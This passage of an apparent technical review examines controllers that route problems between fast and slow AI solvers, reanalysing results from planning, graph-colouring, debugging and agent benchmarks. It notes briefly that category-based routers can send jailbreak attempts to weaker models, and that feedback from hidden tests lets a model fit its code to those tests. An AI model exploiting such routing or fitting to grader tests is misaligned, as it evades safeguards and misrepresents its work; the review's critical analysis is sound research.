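| Plansformer and reuse | 671 | 18.5 | 0.90 | at most 596 |
| Reuse at random | 587 | 12.2 | 0.80 | at most 540 |
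| **Epistemic (240 problems)** | | | | |
| EFP 2.0 alone | 149 | 42.7 | 0.62 | 149 |
| Reuse by Jaccard | 222 | 14.5 | 0.81 | at most 169 |
| Reuse by Levenshtein | 207 | 19.6 | 0.89 | unclear |
| Both kinds of reuse | 197 | 20.0 | 0.67 | at most 127 |
| Reuse at random | 181 | 27.8 | 0.66 | at most 138 |

The last column works like this. The best classical version solved 671 problems, but its average of 0.90 over 700 problems adds up to only 630. The missing 41 points must come from partial plans, and each of those loses at most half a point, so at least 82 of the 671 plans were partial. Allowing for rounding in the average, at least 75 were, which leaves at most 596 full solutions. FastDownward alone fully solved 586. Plan-SOFAI's lead of 85 problems therefore consists almost entirely of plans that achieve only some of the goals, and it took half as long again on average. Plansformer without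 reuse produced fewer full solutions than FastDownward. (The Levenshtein row has no bound because its printed average is impossible: 0.89 of 240 is about 214, more than the 207 problems it solved.)

The epistemic results are better. Reuse by Jaccard solved 73 more problems than the planner in a third of the time, though at most 20 of those can be additional full solutions. The group argues that partial plans are worth having here because some problems have no complete solution and an epistemic planner can't always detect that. That argument is reasonable if each goal has value on its own. A user who needs every goal met can set the acceptance threshold to 1.

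The epistemic system solved fewer problems when it combined the two kinds of reuse than when it used either alone. The combined version accepted a fast plan 115 times, compared with 86 for Jaccard and 74 for Levenshtein. The group explains that when the system accepts a fast plan, the planner doesn't solve that problem, which leaves fewer good plans in memory to reuse. The deferral rule doesn't account for this effect because it values a slow call only by the answer to the current problem.

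*Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* repeats the planning test under a stricter rule, in which the controller accepts only plans that achieve every goal. The test used 100 generated problems in each of six classical domains. The controller simulated Plansformer's plan and returned it if it worked. Otherwise, it called the planner if it expected, based on similar problems, that the planner would finish in time. One version used FastDownward, set to look for the shortest plan. The other used LPG, which uses local search and produces valid plans that are often longer than necessary.

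| System | Average time (s) | Correct plans | Shortest possible plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer alone | 2.21 | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| FastDownward alone | 17.07 | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Plansformer, then FastDownward | 8.72 | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| LPG alone | 0.66 | 100% | 45.5% |
| Plansformer, then LPG | 2.44 | 100% | 76.2% |

The cascade with FastDownward solved more problems than either Plansformer or FastDownward alone and halved FastDownward's average time. The whole gain over FastDownward came from two domains where FastDownward often ran out of time. In Blocksworld, Plansformer solved 68 problems, FastDownward 51 and the cascade 83, so FastDownward solved 15 of the 32 problems that Plansformer failed. In Briefcaseworld, calling FastDownward did not improve on Plansformer's score. In the other four domains, FastDownward alone solved everything in about a tenth of a second, while the cascade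 took about two seconds because it ran the language model first. An up-front router that recognised the domain would have been faster there.

LPG weakens the case for the cascade further. It solved all 600 problems in less than a third of the time that Plansformer took, so the solver meant to be fast was the slower one. The cascade's benefit was shorter plans, but the checker doesn't test for length, because a simulation shows only that a plan works. The controller therefore keeps any valid plan from Plansformer, even if LPG would have found a shorter one. Running both on every problem and keeping the shorter valid plan would take about 2.9 seconds instead of 2.44, and would find at least as many shortest plans.

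A planner's speed depends heavily on what the user asks for. When Valmeekam and colleagues let FastDownward return any valid plan, it solved all 600 of their small Blocksworld problems in an average of 0.12 seconds each. o1-preview solved 97.8% of them and averaged 40 seconds. If a problem has a good symbolic planner and doesn't require the shortest plan, a designer may not need a second solver.

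### SOFAI-LM: sending the errors back

Plan-SOFAI's controller uses the check only to accept or reject a plan. SOFAI-LM, the system in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, also uses it to improve the next attempt. A language model proposes an answer, and the controller scores it. If the answer is correct, the system returns it. If not, the controller lists the errors for the model, sometimes with a small solved example, and the model tries again. After T attempts, or sooner if the score stops improving, the controller calls a reasoning model.

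For graph colouring, the score is the share of edges that connect vertices of different colours. The paper's example has ten vertices, 12 edges and four colours. The model's first attempt gives colour 3 to vertices f, h, i and j. The edges f–i, h–i, h–j and i–j then connect vertices of the same colour, so the score is 8/12, or 0.67. If the second attempt fixes all four conflicts but gives the connected vertices a and c the same colour, it scores 11/12. With a limit of two attempts, the controller then calls the reasoning model. If the second attempt scores 12/12, the system returns it.

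The printed feedback on the first attempt lists three conflicts but omits f–i, so a model that fixed only the listed errors could fail again. The omission may be a mistake in the illustration. The message also contains a solved example, the triangle h–i–j with three different colours, which correctly colours most of the part the model got wrong. If the experiments used hints like this, the controller was solving a little of the problem itself.

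The main experiments used Granite 3.3, an IBM language model with 8 billion parameters, as the fast solver, and a version of DeepSeek R1 of the same size as the slow one. The graphs had 5 to 25 vertices, with 100 graphs of each size and edge densities from 10% to 90%. The debugging problems came from the Python and C++ parts of DebugBench, a collection of 4,253 programs with planted bugs. The programming site LeetCode ran each repair against hidden tests and returned the share that passed, along with the input, expected output and actual output of the last failing test.

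On the 25-vertex graphs, the best feedback listed each conflict on its own line, and the best memory held only past problems with their correct solutions. Adding the full history of attempts and feedback to the memory lowered the success rate and took longer. The first five attempts brought the largest improvement, and the success rate then rose more slowly up to 15 attempts.

The complete system solved 42% of the 25-vertex graphs, and the reasoning model alone solved 2%. In debugging, the system repaired 70% of the Python programs and 73% of the C++ programs, compared with 37% and 40% for the reasoning model.

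### What to hand to the slow solver

When the fast solver stops without a solution, the controller has a record of the failed attempts and their errors. Plan-SOFAI does not pass this record to its slow planner and only keeps an acceptable fast plan in reserve. A reasoning model can read such a record, so SOFAI-LM tested giving it the problem alone, with the best attempt, or with the full history of attempts and feedback.

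For graph colouring, giving the reasoning model only the problem produced the highest success rate with every pair of models. In debugging, including earlier attempts helped, and the full history usually helped most but generally took more time. The group conjectures that the results differ because of how much of an attempt needs correcting. A planted bug affects one part of a program, so a failed repair is mostly right and rules out one possible fix. A wrong colouring may need changes across the whole graph, and a reasoning model that starts from it may keep too much of it.

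The two tasks also differ in whether the history contains new information. In debugging, it includes results from hidden tests, which the reasoning model could not get from the problem alone. In colouring, the model can work out every listed conflict from the edges and the attempted colours. The history might therefore help in debugging because of this new information, however local the error is. An experimenter could test this by giving the reasoning model the test results without the failed repairs, or by changing the colour of one vertex in correctly coloured graphs, so that the repair is local but the feedback holds no new information. Until somebody runs such tests, it makes sense to pass on facts that the slow solver can't work out itself, and to include failed attempts only where a trial on that kind of problem shows a gain.

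### Is the gain from routing or from checking?

SOFAI-LM's comparison with the reasoning model is uneven. Granite had up to 15 attempts, a checker to pick out a correct one and a message about its errors after each failure, while DeepSeek had one attempt and no checker. The result shows that a small model with a checker and retries can beat a small reasoning model without them, but it doesn't show that routing between the two helps.

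Routing can't have contributed much on the graphs. All models ran at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. If the controller passed on only the problem itself, which worked best, the reasoning model should have answered just as it did alone. It solved 2% of the graphs alone, so it can have added only about two points to the 42%. The other 40 came from the fast model, the checker and the retries.

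The debugging result has a different weakness, because the tests that graded each repair also supplied the feedback. Over 15 attempts, the fast model could see the expected outputs of up to 14 hidden tests and adjust its code to fit them, while the reasoning model, when run on its own, saw none. Holding back some tests for the final grade would show how many repairs were genuine.

The paper's claims about speed are also hard to reconcile. It describes the reasoning model as "faster on average" on the graphs, then reports in the next sentence that the retry loop solved more problems in much less time. Its supplementary results suggest that which approach is faster depends on the graph size and the models. The reasoning version of Granite, for example, was faster than the loop on graphs of up to 15 vertices and slower on larger ones. Both main models are also small and date from 2025. The controller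 has little reason to call a slow solver that fails on 98% of the problems, and a much stronger one could change both the ranking and the value of deferral.

Separating these effects takes three comparisons:

| Comparison | Effect it measures |
|---|---|
| Reasoning model with checker and retries, against the same model alone | Checking |
| Fast model with detailed feedback, against the same model simply asked again | The content of the feedback |
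| Cascade, against the better of the two models, each with the checker and the same total time | Routing |

Valmeekam and colleagues made the first comparison in 2024, ten months before SOFAI-LM appeared. They tested o1 on planning, scheduling and graph colouring, and found that it performed better in a loop with a checker. The checker also guaranteed that any answer the system accepted was correct. They also argued that an ordinary language model with a checker can sometimes match o1 at a much lower cost, which is consistent with the SOFAI-LM result.

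Stechly and colleagues made the second comparison for GPT-4, using 100 problems per task and up to 15 attempts. On graph colouring, GPT-4 solved 34% to 38% with feedback and 40% when they only repeated the prompt, a difference well within chance. In Blocksworld, it solved 87% with feedback that named the first faulty step and 68% when they repeated the prompt. This seems to fit the SOFAI-LM group's conjecture, since a faulty step is a local error. But feedback didn't help on the same planning problems when the names of objects and actions were disguised (8% against 9%), so local errors are not enough to make feedback useful.

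Feedback also makes prompts longer. If each failed attempt and its feedback are together as long as the problem, a loop that resends the full history processes 120 problem-lengths of text over 15 attempts, compared with 15 for a loop that only repeats the question. SOFAI-LM's experiments can't show whether its feedback is worth the longer prompts, because a model at temperature 0 that gets the same question again repeats its answer. A fair baseline would raise the temperature and give Granite the same number of attempts without feedback.

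The SOFAI-LM experiments also lack the third comparison, which measures the effect of routing. It would need little beyond the existing setup, because the checker works on any model's answers. DeepSeek and Granite would each get the checker and as many attempts as fit into the time the cascade uses. If the cascade still solved more problems than either model alone, some of the gain would be due to the controller's decision to switch models.

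## Can a controller learn when to deliberate?

Nearly every controller so far has followed a hand-written rule, even when the numbers in it came from data. A designer can instead train the controller, and what it learns then depends mostly on the training signal. Some controllers learn from the outcome of a whole task, and others learn from labels showing which questions are hard. A few learn to mark the hard part of a single problem.

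### Learning from outcomes

In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna train a controller for an agent that has to reach a goal as quickly as possible. At each decision, the controller either takes a single step chosen by a reactive policy or makes a short, medium or long plan and carries it out to the end. The reactive policy is a set of neural networks that learned by imitating the planner on half of the tasks, so it may do badly on the rest. The planner runs A*, a standard search algorithm, on a perfect model of the environment. It finds good moves on any task but takes time.

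Each step in the world takes 1 unit of time, and planning *k* steps ahead takes another αk, so the total reward for a plan of length *k* is −αk − k. Labiosa and Hanna set α to 0.5, so a ten-step plan takes 15 units, and reacting is better whenever the reactive policy can reach the same point in fewer than 15 steps. Reinforcement learning adjusts the controller's choices based on the total time each episode takes, without labels for which choice was right.

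The controller's only inputs are the reactive policy's uncertainty, the distance to the goal, and the option the controller chose last, along with the same three values for its three previous decisions. The uncertainty score comes from an ensemble of four networks. If the agent's actions are continuous, the score is the variance among the four proposed movements, and if the agent picks from a list of moves, it is the entropy of the networks' averaged probabilities.

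Labiosa and Hanna withhold the raw state, such as the map of a maze, from the controller. A controller that read the map would have the same weakness as the reactive policy, because it would have learned from some maps and could misjudge others. An uncertainty score can keep its meaning on a new map, and it changes when the reactive policy improves. The design depends on the four networks disagreeing where they are wrong, so it would fail on unfamiliar inputs where they agree on a wrong answer.

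The table gives the average return in five environments, over 300 test episodes for each of 30 training runs. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Environment | Learned controller | Always reactive | Best fixed plan length | Reactive share of the controller's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push (push three boxes onto targets) | −24.3 | −133.0 | −44.7 (medium) | 44% |
| DoorKey (fetch a key, unlock a door, reach a goal) | −25.1 | −135.2 | −27.2 (medium) | 24% |
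| Fetch (steer a robot arm around obstacles) | −12.2 | −132.4 | −30.0 (long) | 77% |
| Maze | −19.3 | −56.2 | −24.5 (long) | 51% |
| Navigation (continuous movement to a goal) | −39.6 | −140.8 | −41.2 (short) | 20% |

Labiosa and Hanna compared the learned controller only with strategies that make the same choice every time. It beat all of them, although its lead in Navigation was only 4%. They did not test choosing at random at the controller's rates, or a simple rule that plans whenever uncertainty passes a threshold. Either might achieve some of the same gain.

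Their ablation helps a little with this question. Averaged over the five environments, the return fell from −24.1 to −43.5 without the history of earlier decisions, and to −36.8 without the uncertainty score. Most of both losses came from Box Push, where a wrong push can be impossible to undo. The return there fell to −110.7 without history and −73.9 without uncertainty. In the other four environments, the average fell only from −24.1 to −26.8 without history and −27.6 without uncertainty. A threshold rule uses uncertainty but no history, so Box Push is the best evidence that learning adds something to such a rule. Removing the distance to the goal improved the Box Push return to −20.9.

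The controller also responded sensibly to changed conditions. It reacted more often when the reactive policy could handle more of the tasks, and planned less when the penalty for planning was higher. When Labiosa and Hanna added slight random disturbances to the agent's actions, the reactive share rose from about 45% to 70%, mainly because the controller stopped using long plans. It was less good at choosing how far ahead to plan, since a higher planning penalty made it reduce its use of short, medium and long plans in roughly equal proportion.

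In three of the environments, Labiosa and Hanna let the reactive policy keep learning from the planner's moves. The four networks came to agree, and the controller eventually used the reactive policy every time. SOFAI's designers wanted the same shift from slow to fast, and here the fast solver can generalise to some extent. The controller calls the planner where the reactive policy is weak, so the planner produces the examples that are most useful for training it. Labiosa and Hanna leave open whether the controller would notice if the reactive policy got worse.

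Learning from outcomes is harder for language-model agents, which may take 20 steps before it is clear whether the task succeeded. In *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) train a controller that picks a small or a large model at each step. They first run every training task five times with each model alone. A task is easy if the small model succeeds at least four times, hard if the small model is unreliable but the large one can succeed, and intractable if the large one always fails. On easy and intractable tasks, the controller learns to copy the small model's run, which keeps costs down when neither model can succeed. For hard tasks, they mix the two models at random in varying proportions and use the cheapest successful run as the example.

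Reinforcement learning then refines the controller. Zhang and colleagues report that it matched the large model's success at a fraction of the cost on three benchmarks. It did not fully adapt to strict spending caps that it had not trained with.

### Learning from labelled answers

FrugalGPT (2023) and RouteLLM (2024) set the pattern for routing single questions among language models. FrugalGPT is a cascade that calls models in order of price and uses a small trained model to score each answer and decide whether to stop. RouteLLM chooses between a weak and a strong model before either one answers, using a router trained on records of which answers people preferred. Later routers usually choose among many models. According to *The Routing Plateau* (2026), they look up similar past questions, predict each model's chance of being right, or rank the models against each other, and all of them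 perform far below a perfect selector.

Another line of work manages one budget over many requests, since a developer with $100 a month cares about total spending. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026) learns while it spends the budget, and *SeqRoute* (2026) learns from stored records. RouteLLM has become a baseline. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) tested a variant of it on four benchmarks, and the variant reached the quality of the strongest single model on only one.

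### ODAR: predicting difficulty from the question

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ODAR*, use GPT-5.1 as the fast solver and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the slow one. Their controller predicts a difficulty score from the question alone. To create the training labels, they gave each of 2,000 questions the score

d = 0.5 × (time people need ÷ longest time in the set) + 0.5 × (1 if the fast solver was wrong, 0 if right)

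Where no human solving times existed, the length of the worked solution replaced them. A small model then learned to predict *d* from 24 features of the question, including its length, its reading level, the presence of mathematical symbols, words such as "prove", and the estimated probability that it is about mathematics or code.

If *d* is below 0.3, the fast solver answers alone. From 0.3 to 0.7, the slow solver checks the fast answer and writes its own. At 0.7 or above, the slow solver writes five answers. The three cases take one, two and six calls and cover 41%, 35% and 24% of questions, for an average of 2.55 calls. The formula gives any question the fast solver got wrong a score of at least 0.5, so its label never puts it in the one-call group.

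ODAR then chooses among the candidate answers without a checker. It scores each answer by how improbable its text was under the model that wrote it, averaged per character, and adds a penalty if that improbability varied a lot between tokens. Because some models are generally more confident than others, it rescales the scores for each model and picks the answer with the lowest score. Ma and colleagues derive the score from the free-energy principle, a theory from neuroscience, but their approximations reduce it to a confidence score close to perplexity, plus the penalty for variation.

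The paper reports an average accuracy of 89.6% on 23 benchmarks, against 83.6% for self-consistency, which samples several answers and keeps the most common. But the rows in its table average 84.0% and 78.7%, so the gain is 5.3 points instead of 6.0. The slow solver was less accurate than the fast one on all 23 benchmarks when each answered once, so the gain must come from having several candidates and choosing well among them.

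The claimed saving has a similar problem. Ma and colleagues compare ODAR's 2.55 calls with five for self-consistency, but they also list a Claude call at three times the cost of a GPT-5.1 call. If every slow call costs that much, ODAR uses about 5.65 units per question, more than the 5 for self-consistency. Their open-weight version is better evidence for a saving. With Llama 4 Scout as the fast solver and DeepSeek V3.2 as the slow one, it scored 84.4% on eight benchmarks at a cost of about 4.5 units, while self-consistency with DeepSeek scored 82.0% at a cost of 25 units.

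To test the controller, Ma and colleagues assigned questions to the three paths at random, in the same overall proportions as ODAR. Accuracy fell by 8.3 points. This is a good test, but the proportions match only over the whole set of benchmarks. ODAR sends 93% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, down the six-call path, while random assignment sends 24%. ODAR therefore made more than twice as many calls as random assignment on that benchmark. Much of the 8.3-point difference could come from recognising which benchmark a question belongs to. Random assignment within each benchmark would show how much.

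Routers that rely on surface features are also easy to fool. When Ma and colleagues made questions look more complex than they were, accuracy barely changed but cost rose by 154%. When they made hard questions look simple, accuracy fell by 6.4%. More worryingly, the survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes how routers that go by a question's category can send jailbreak attempts to weaker, less safe models.

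### Learning to split one problem

A hard problem may have easy parts. *System-1.x* (Saha, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) trains a controller to divide a planning problem into sub-goals and mark each one easy or hard. A fast planner writes the steps for the easy sub-goals directly, and a slow planner writes out a search for the hard ones. All three components are versions of the same 7-billion-parameter language model. In one five-by-five maze, the controller marked the first stretch hard, because it crossed an area with several walls, and marked the last step easy.

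The training labels come from a hand-written measure of hardness, which in mazes is the number of obstacles in the rectangle between two points. The user sets a number *x* between 0 and 1. If *x* is 0.5, the easier half of the training problems go entirely to the fast planner. In each remaining problem, the labelling program marks a stretch of half the plan's steps as hard, choosing the one with the most obstacles inside it and the fewest on either side. After training, the user can push the controller towards the slow planner by adding a bias to its choices.

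Saha and colleagues measure computation as the number of positions a planner examines. In mazes, the fast planner alone found a valid path 48.7% of the time after examining about 3 positions, and the slow planner alone found one 94% of the time after examining 24.4. The combined system with *x* at 0.5 found one 70.4% of the time after examining 13.6. As a baseline, they cut off the slow planner so that it examined the same number of positions on average, and it found a valid path only 37.2% of the time. This baseline is weak because a search that stops halfway usually hasn't found a path.

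Random deferral is a much harder test. Sending a random half of the mazes to the slow planner would examine 13.7 positions on average and produce about 71% valid paths, so the controller gained nothing over random deferral. Saha and colleagues report that a trained controller beat a random one by 79.5% to 70.5%, but 79.5% is also their score for a controller that doesn't split problems and examines 17.4 positions. Random deferral with 17.4 positions would reach about 79%, so the trained controller's lead probably comes from extra search.

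The results in Blocksworld are more encouraging. Saha and colleagues trained on plans of up to six steps and tested on plans of seven to ten. The fast planner solved 9% of the test problems, and the slow one solved 28% while examining 55 positions. The combined system solved 25% while examining 30 positions, and random deferral would solve about 18% with the same number. Splitting helps here because it gives the fast planner short pieces like the ones it trained on. But there were only 200 test problems, so the seven-point lead is not much more than two standard errors.

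Later systems take their labels from results instead of a hand-written measure. In *Route-and-Reason*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) split a question into subtasks and assign each to a model sized for its estimated difficulty. They try smaller models if the final answer is right and larger ones if it is wrong. The assignments this search finds become training examples, and reinforcement learning then improves the splitter and the assigner in turn. Shao and colleagues report 86.85% lower costs on four benchmarks, with slightly better accuracy than their baselines.

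*RouteGoT* (2026) sends subtasks to models with 4, 8 or 30 billion parameters. When the budget rules out further splitting, a model answers directly from the outline of subtasks. *Uno-Orchestra* (2026) trains a single model to decide both how to split the task and which model or tool gets each part, under one cost budget.

### When a solver is replaced

A label such as "the fast solver fails on this" describes a particular fast solver. In the worked example earlier, a controller deferred 380 of 1,000 problems, 240 of them errors by the fast solver. Suppose a new fast solver fixes half of those errors. A controller that still uses the old labels defers the same 380 problems, but about 120 of those calls become unnecessary, and they use 2.4 of the system's 8.6 units per problem. If the new solver instead fails on different problems, the controller does not catch those errors.

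The 2026 survey lists this staleness among the main ways routers fail, and *LLMRank* (2025) notes that many routers need complete retraining whenever a new model arrives. There are few published measurements of how much accuracy or money a router loses after a model is swapped, so the size of the problem is uncertain. ODAR is clearly vulnerable, since half of every difficulty label records whether GPT-5.1 got the question right.

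One remedy is to describe the models as well as the questions. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) credits Jitkrittum and colleagues (2025) with a router that places both in a common feature space, so it keeps working when models are added or removed. Somebody still has to run each new model on sample questions to place it in that space. Labiosa and Hanna's controller avoids part of the problem because its main input comes from the current reactive policy. However, it learned the planner's value by trial and error, so it would still need retraining for a slower or weaker planner.

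### The outcome that nobody recorded

The deferral rule compares the two solvers on the same problem, but a working system normally records only the result from the solver it used. This can mislead a controller that learns from the records. Suppose an existing router sends easy questions to a small model, which gets 95% right, and hard ones to a large model, which gets 70% right. The records make the small model look better, although it might get only 40% of the hard questions right.

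Designers collect training data for the controller in different ways. Zhang and colleagues run both models on every training task, which takes ten full runs per task before any learning starts. Lai and colleagues use benchmarks that store every model's result for every question, which few companies would pay to collect for their own traffic. Labiosa and Hanna's controller tries both kinds of option during training, which is easy in a simulator. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* tries out models while serving real requests, so every trial uses some of the user's budget. *SeqRoute* avoids this by learning only from stored data, but it then depends on what the records cover.

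ODAR's labels record whether the fast solver failed but not whether the slow one would have succeeded, so a question that neither can answer still looks like a good candidate for six calls. Ma and colleagues examined 100 of ODAR's wrong answers and attributed 66 to knowledge or reasoning that the models lacked. The difficulty estimate had sent only 8 to a path with too few calls. Zhang and colleagues label tasks that neither solver can handle as intractable and send them to the small model.

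### Drift to the strongest model

Lai and colleagues studied routers that score every model for a question, discard those whose predicted price is above a ceiling, and pick the highest-scoring model among the rest. On RouterBench, a benchmark with 11 models of which GPT-4 is the strongest, several routers sent almost every question to GPT-4 once the ceiling was high enough. A perfect selector that chose the cheapest of the equally good models would have used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of the questions.

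On 94.7% of the questions, at least two models of different prices were equally good, so routers could have saved money by choosing the cheaper one. To find out why they didn't, Lai and colleagues split each score into the model's average over all questions and a part specific to the current question. One type of router chose the expensive model in 97.6% of these ties. It did so in 98.6% when using only the averages and in 46%, close to chance, when using only the question-specific part. The router had learned which model was best overall and chose it even when a cheaper one was equally good. It did the same on the questions it had trained on, so unfamiliar questions were not the cause.

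The deferral rule would choose the cheaper model in such ties, but a price ceiling ignores cost differences among the models below it. Jev, the typed-decision model, also overpaid when Lai and colleagues used it as a router. On RouterBench, almost 98% of its good choices cost more than necessary. Lai and colleagues had told it to consider only quality, so we can learn little about Jev from this result.

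A router called EquiRouter learns to rank the better model first and, when two models are equally good, the cheaper one. It matched the strongest model's quality at 78% to 95% of that model's cost, depending on the benchmark, while most of the other routers often failed to reach that quality. Removing the preference for the cheaper model in ties raised the cost of matching the strongest model by at most 1.5 percentage points, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the training.

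Other researchers have seen the same tendency. *LLMRank* found that many routing methods end up sending most questions to the single best model at a given cost. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), most routers relied on the strong model, especially for mathematics and coding. Unfamiliar problems can have a similar effect. Saha and colleagues' controller without sub-goals marked almost every Blocksworld problem as hard when the plans were longer than those in its training data.

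A controller can also drift toward overusing the small model. Zhang and colleagues describe how this happens in a common form of reinforcement learning, which compares several attempts at the same task. If every attempt fails, the cheapest still ranks highest, and over time the controller learns to use the small model for everything. They prevent this by also comparing each attempt with the cheapest successful run they found before training, so a cheap failure no longer counts as progress.

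## What changes when decisions come in sequence and the world does not wait?

In a long task, each decision affects the next. If a task needs 30 correct steps in a row and the fast solver gets each step right 98% of the time, it completes the task only 55% of the time. Agents often do better than this because they can undo many mistakes, so success also depends on how well the fast solver recovers. ReDAct's small model, for example, made frequent mistakes but still completed about two thirds of its household tasks alone.

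Fast solvers often recover badly when something goes wrong. *SwiftSage* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) trained a small language model to imitate a program that always took the shortest correct route through a science experiment. The model did well in the first steps, but when it met a problem such as a broken stove, it tended to repeat useless actions. Its training examples contained no mistakes, so they didn't show how to fix one.

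Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, found a similar gap in Jev, the typed-decision model. It picked the right software tool for a request 200 times out of 200, but completed 39 of 100 tasks that required it to find its way around a text game called MapReader and retrieve something. It completed all 36 tasks in which it never took the same action a third time in the same visible situation, and only 3 of the other 64.

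A confidence score covers one action at a time, so it can fail to detect that an agent is getting nowhere. Opening a closed microwave is reasonable, and so is closing an open one, but an agent that keeps alternating between the two makes no progress. Agent designers therefore often use a *progress trigger*, a rule that calls the slow solver when the agent is stuck, blocked or repeating itself.

### What should count as being stuck?

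SwiftSage, the system that Lin and colleagues built, pairs the small imitating model with GPT-4. It works in ScienceWorld, a text simulator with rooms such as a kitchen and a greenhouse, where a task might be to find out whether an unknown substance conducts electricity. The agent earns points for intermediate results, up to 100 per task. The fast solver acts by default, and the controller calls GPT-4 in any of four cases:

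- the agent has earned no points for five steps
- the fast solver proposes an action that the simulator doesn't allow
- the simulator's reply signals a problem, such as "No known action can match"
- the fast solver is about to make a critical decision, such as giving the result of the experiment

The points make progress easy to measure, but few real tasks award them. Five steps without points can also be normal in an experiment that takes a hundred steps. The printed pseudocode adds up the agent's last five running totals instead of its last five gains, so this trigger could fire only before the agent had earned its first point. The text describes adding up the gains, which makes more sense, and the pseudocode may just be imprecise.

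Liu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Cognitive Duality for Adaptive Web Agents*, use a trigger that needs no points. Their system, CogniWeb, performs tasks on simulated websites such as a shop and a forum. It switches to the slow solver when the agent has repeated an action three times without success or reached an invalid state. A language model, guided by a few worked examples, also makes some of the switching decisions. Liu and colleagues did not test the rule and the language model separately, so we can't tell which matters more.

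LoopRoute, Yu and colleagues' controller, counts how often the agent has taken each action in each visible state. Its only rule is that if the fast solver proposes an action the agent has already taken twice in the current state, the controller discards the proposal and gives control to a language model. Counting actions without regard to state wouldn't work, because an agent may have good reason to open many doors. The state is a short description with fields such as location, inventory and available actions. It leaves out the step number and the task history because these change at every step, so no state would ever recur if they were included.

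In one example, the goal was to put a cooled tomato in the microwave. Jev put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. When it proposed examining the microwave a third time, the language model took over, opened the door and took out the tomato. Jev then regained control and finished the task at step 34. Without the language model, Jev was still repeating itself when it reached the 100-step limit.

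This rule needs no training and no confidence threshold, but a designer has to choose the fields that define a state for every new environment. If those fields included a clock, no state would ever repeat and the rule would miss every loop. Leaving out an important field would make progress look like a loop. The rule suits text games, where states recur exactly. In a game with continuous movement, states almost never recur exactly, so the designer would need looser measures, such as how far the agent has moved.

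Yu and colleagues also tested whether confidence helps decide when to call the language model. On 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, they called it when the agent was looping or when Jev's confidence fell below 0.15. The agent completed 127 tasks with or without the confidence rule, but the rule increased the number of requests by 73.5%. This is weak evidence against using confidence, because the language model alone completed only 126 tasks, so calling it more often had almost no room to help.

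### Do progress triggers beat simpler rules?

Yu and colleagues tested LoopRoute with seven language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on ALFWorld, MapReader and a cooking game. The table gives success rates, averaged over all seven models in the rows that use a language model. The last row compares the cost of LoopRoute with that of the language model alone.

| Who acts | ALFWorld | MapReader | Cooking |
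|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Jev, with its next choice replacing a repeated action | 88.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Jev with LoopRoute | 98.6% | 99.1% | 84.1% |
| Language model alone | 98.8% | 99.7% | 94.3% |
| Average cost saved by LoopRoute | 71% | 31% | 46% |

Breaking a loop does not always lead the agent to a better plan, as the second row shows. On MapReader, replacing repeated actions cut the number of repeats past the limit from 5,462 to 42, fewer than the 282 under LoopRoute, but the agent still failed 38 of 100 tasks.

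Yu and colleagues also compared LoopRoute with a controller that let GLM-5.3 take over at random steps, about as often as LoopRoute did. The agent completed 99% of the MapReader tasks under LoopRoute and 74% under the random controller. In the cooking games, it completed 86% and 75%, respectively. The random controller returned control after a single action, while LoopRoute allowed two in a row, so longer takeovers may explain part of the advantage. On ALFWorld the gap was only a few points, and the two controllers did not use the language model equally often.

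Better input helped Jev more than LoopRoute did. Jev completed only 14 of 134 ALFWorld tasks when it received just the goal and the latest observation, but 104 when it also received a table of confirmed facts, the task history and the available actions. LoopRoute also saved no language model requests when Yu and colleagues replaced Jev with Laya, a fast solver that completed no MapReader tasks alone. LoopRoute raised the success rate to 88%, but the system made 1,763 requests to the language model, compared with 1,740 when the language model worked alone.

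SwiftSage averaged 84.7 points in ScienceWorld, compared with 49.2 for its fast solver alone. Three agents that called GPT-4 at every step averaged 34 to 45. SwiftSage also used 757 tokens per action, less than half as many as any of them. These agents used different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of switching. The gain also depends on the slow solver. When Lin and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5, SwiftSage averaged 72.8 on short tasks, below the 78.7 that the fast solver scored alone.

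The comparison in CogniWeb is easier to interpret because the same model, GPT-4o, can serve as both solvers. It completed 15.6% of the 812 tasks when it answered directly, using 168 tokens per task, and 46.1% when it reasoned at every step, using 1,504. The version that switched between the two completed 42.0% with 387 tokens. Sending a random sixth of whole tasks to the slow solver would use about as many tokens but complete only about 21%, so choosing individual steps worked much better than choosing tasks at random.

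The success rates may be inflated because the slow solver uses feedback from a grader, which a web agent in real use would rarely have. According to CogniWeb's pseudocode, the benchmark's grader scores each finished task, and the slow solver stores a summary of what went well or badly for later use. Without this memory, the slow solver's success rate fell from 46.1% to 22.4%.

### Mistakes that never become a loop

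A progress trigger can act only after something has gone wrong. In the cooking game, a wrong action can permanently ruin an ingredient the recipe requires. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each won all 100 cooking games alone but only 83 with LoopRoute. With either model, all 17 losses followed an irreversible action by Jev.

SwiftSage's trigger for critical decisions covers irreversible mistakes because it calls the slow solver before the agent acts. In ScienceWorld, the agent has to "focus on" the right object to complete many tasks, and focusing on the wrong one can end the attempt. SwiftSage therefore calls GPT-4 before the fast solver can take this action. A cooking agent could do the same before cutting or heating. This follows from the deferral rule, since one wrong cut loses the game and the slow call costs the same as any other. The trigger needs a list of irreversible actions, which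 is easy to write for a cooking game but much harder for a web browser.

### When should the slow solver give control back?

After a trigger fires, the slow solver has to act long enough to get the agent out of trouble. In SwiftSage, GPT-4 first writes a plan and then turns its next sub-goal into a list of about five actions. The agent carries them out one by one and returns to the fast solver when the list is empty, or sooner if two actions in a row fail. Writing several actions per call is one reason SwiftSage uses so few tokens. CogniWeb instead chooses between its solvers at every step.

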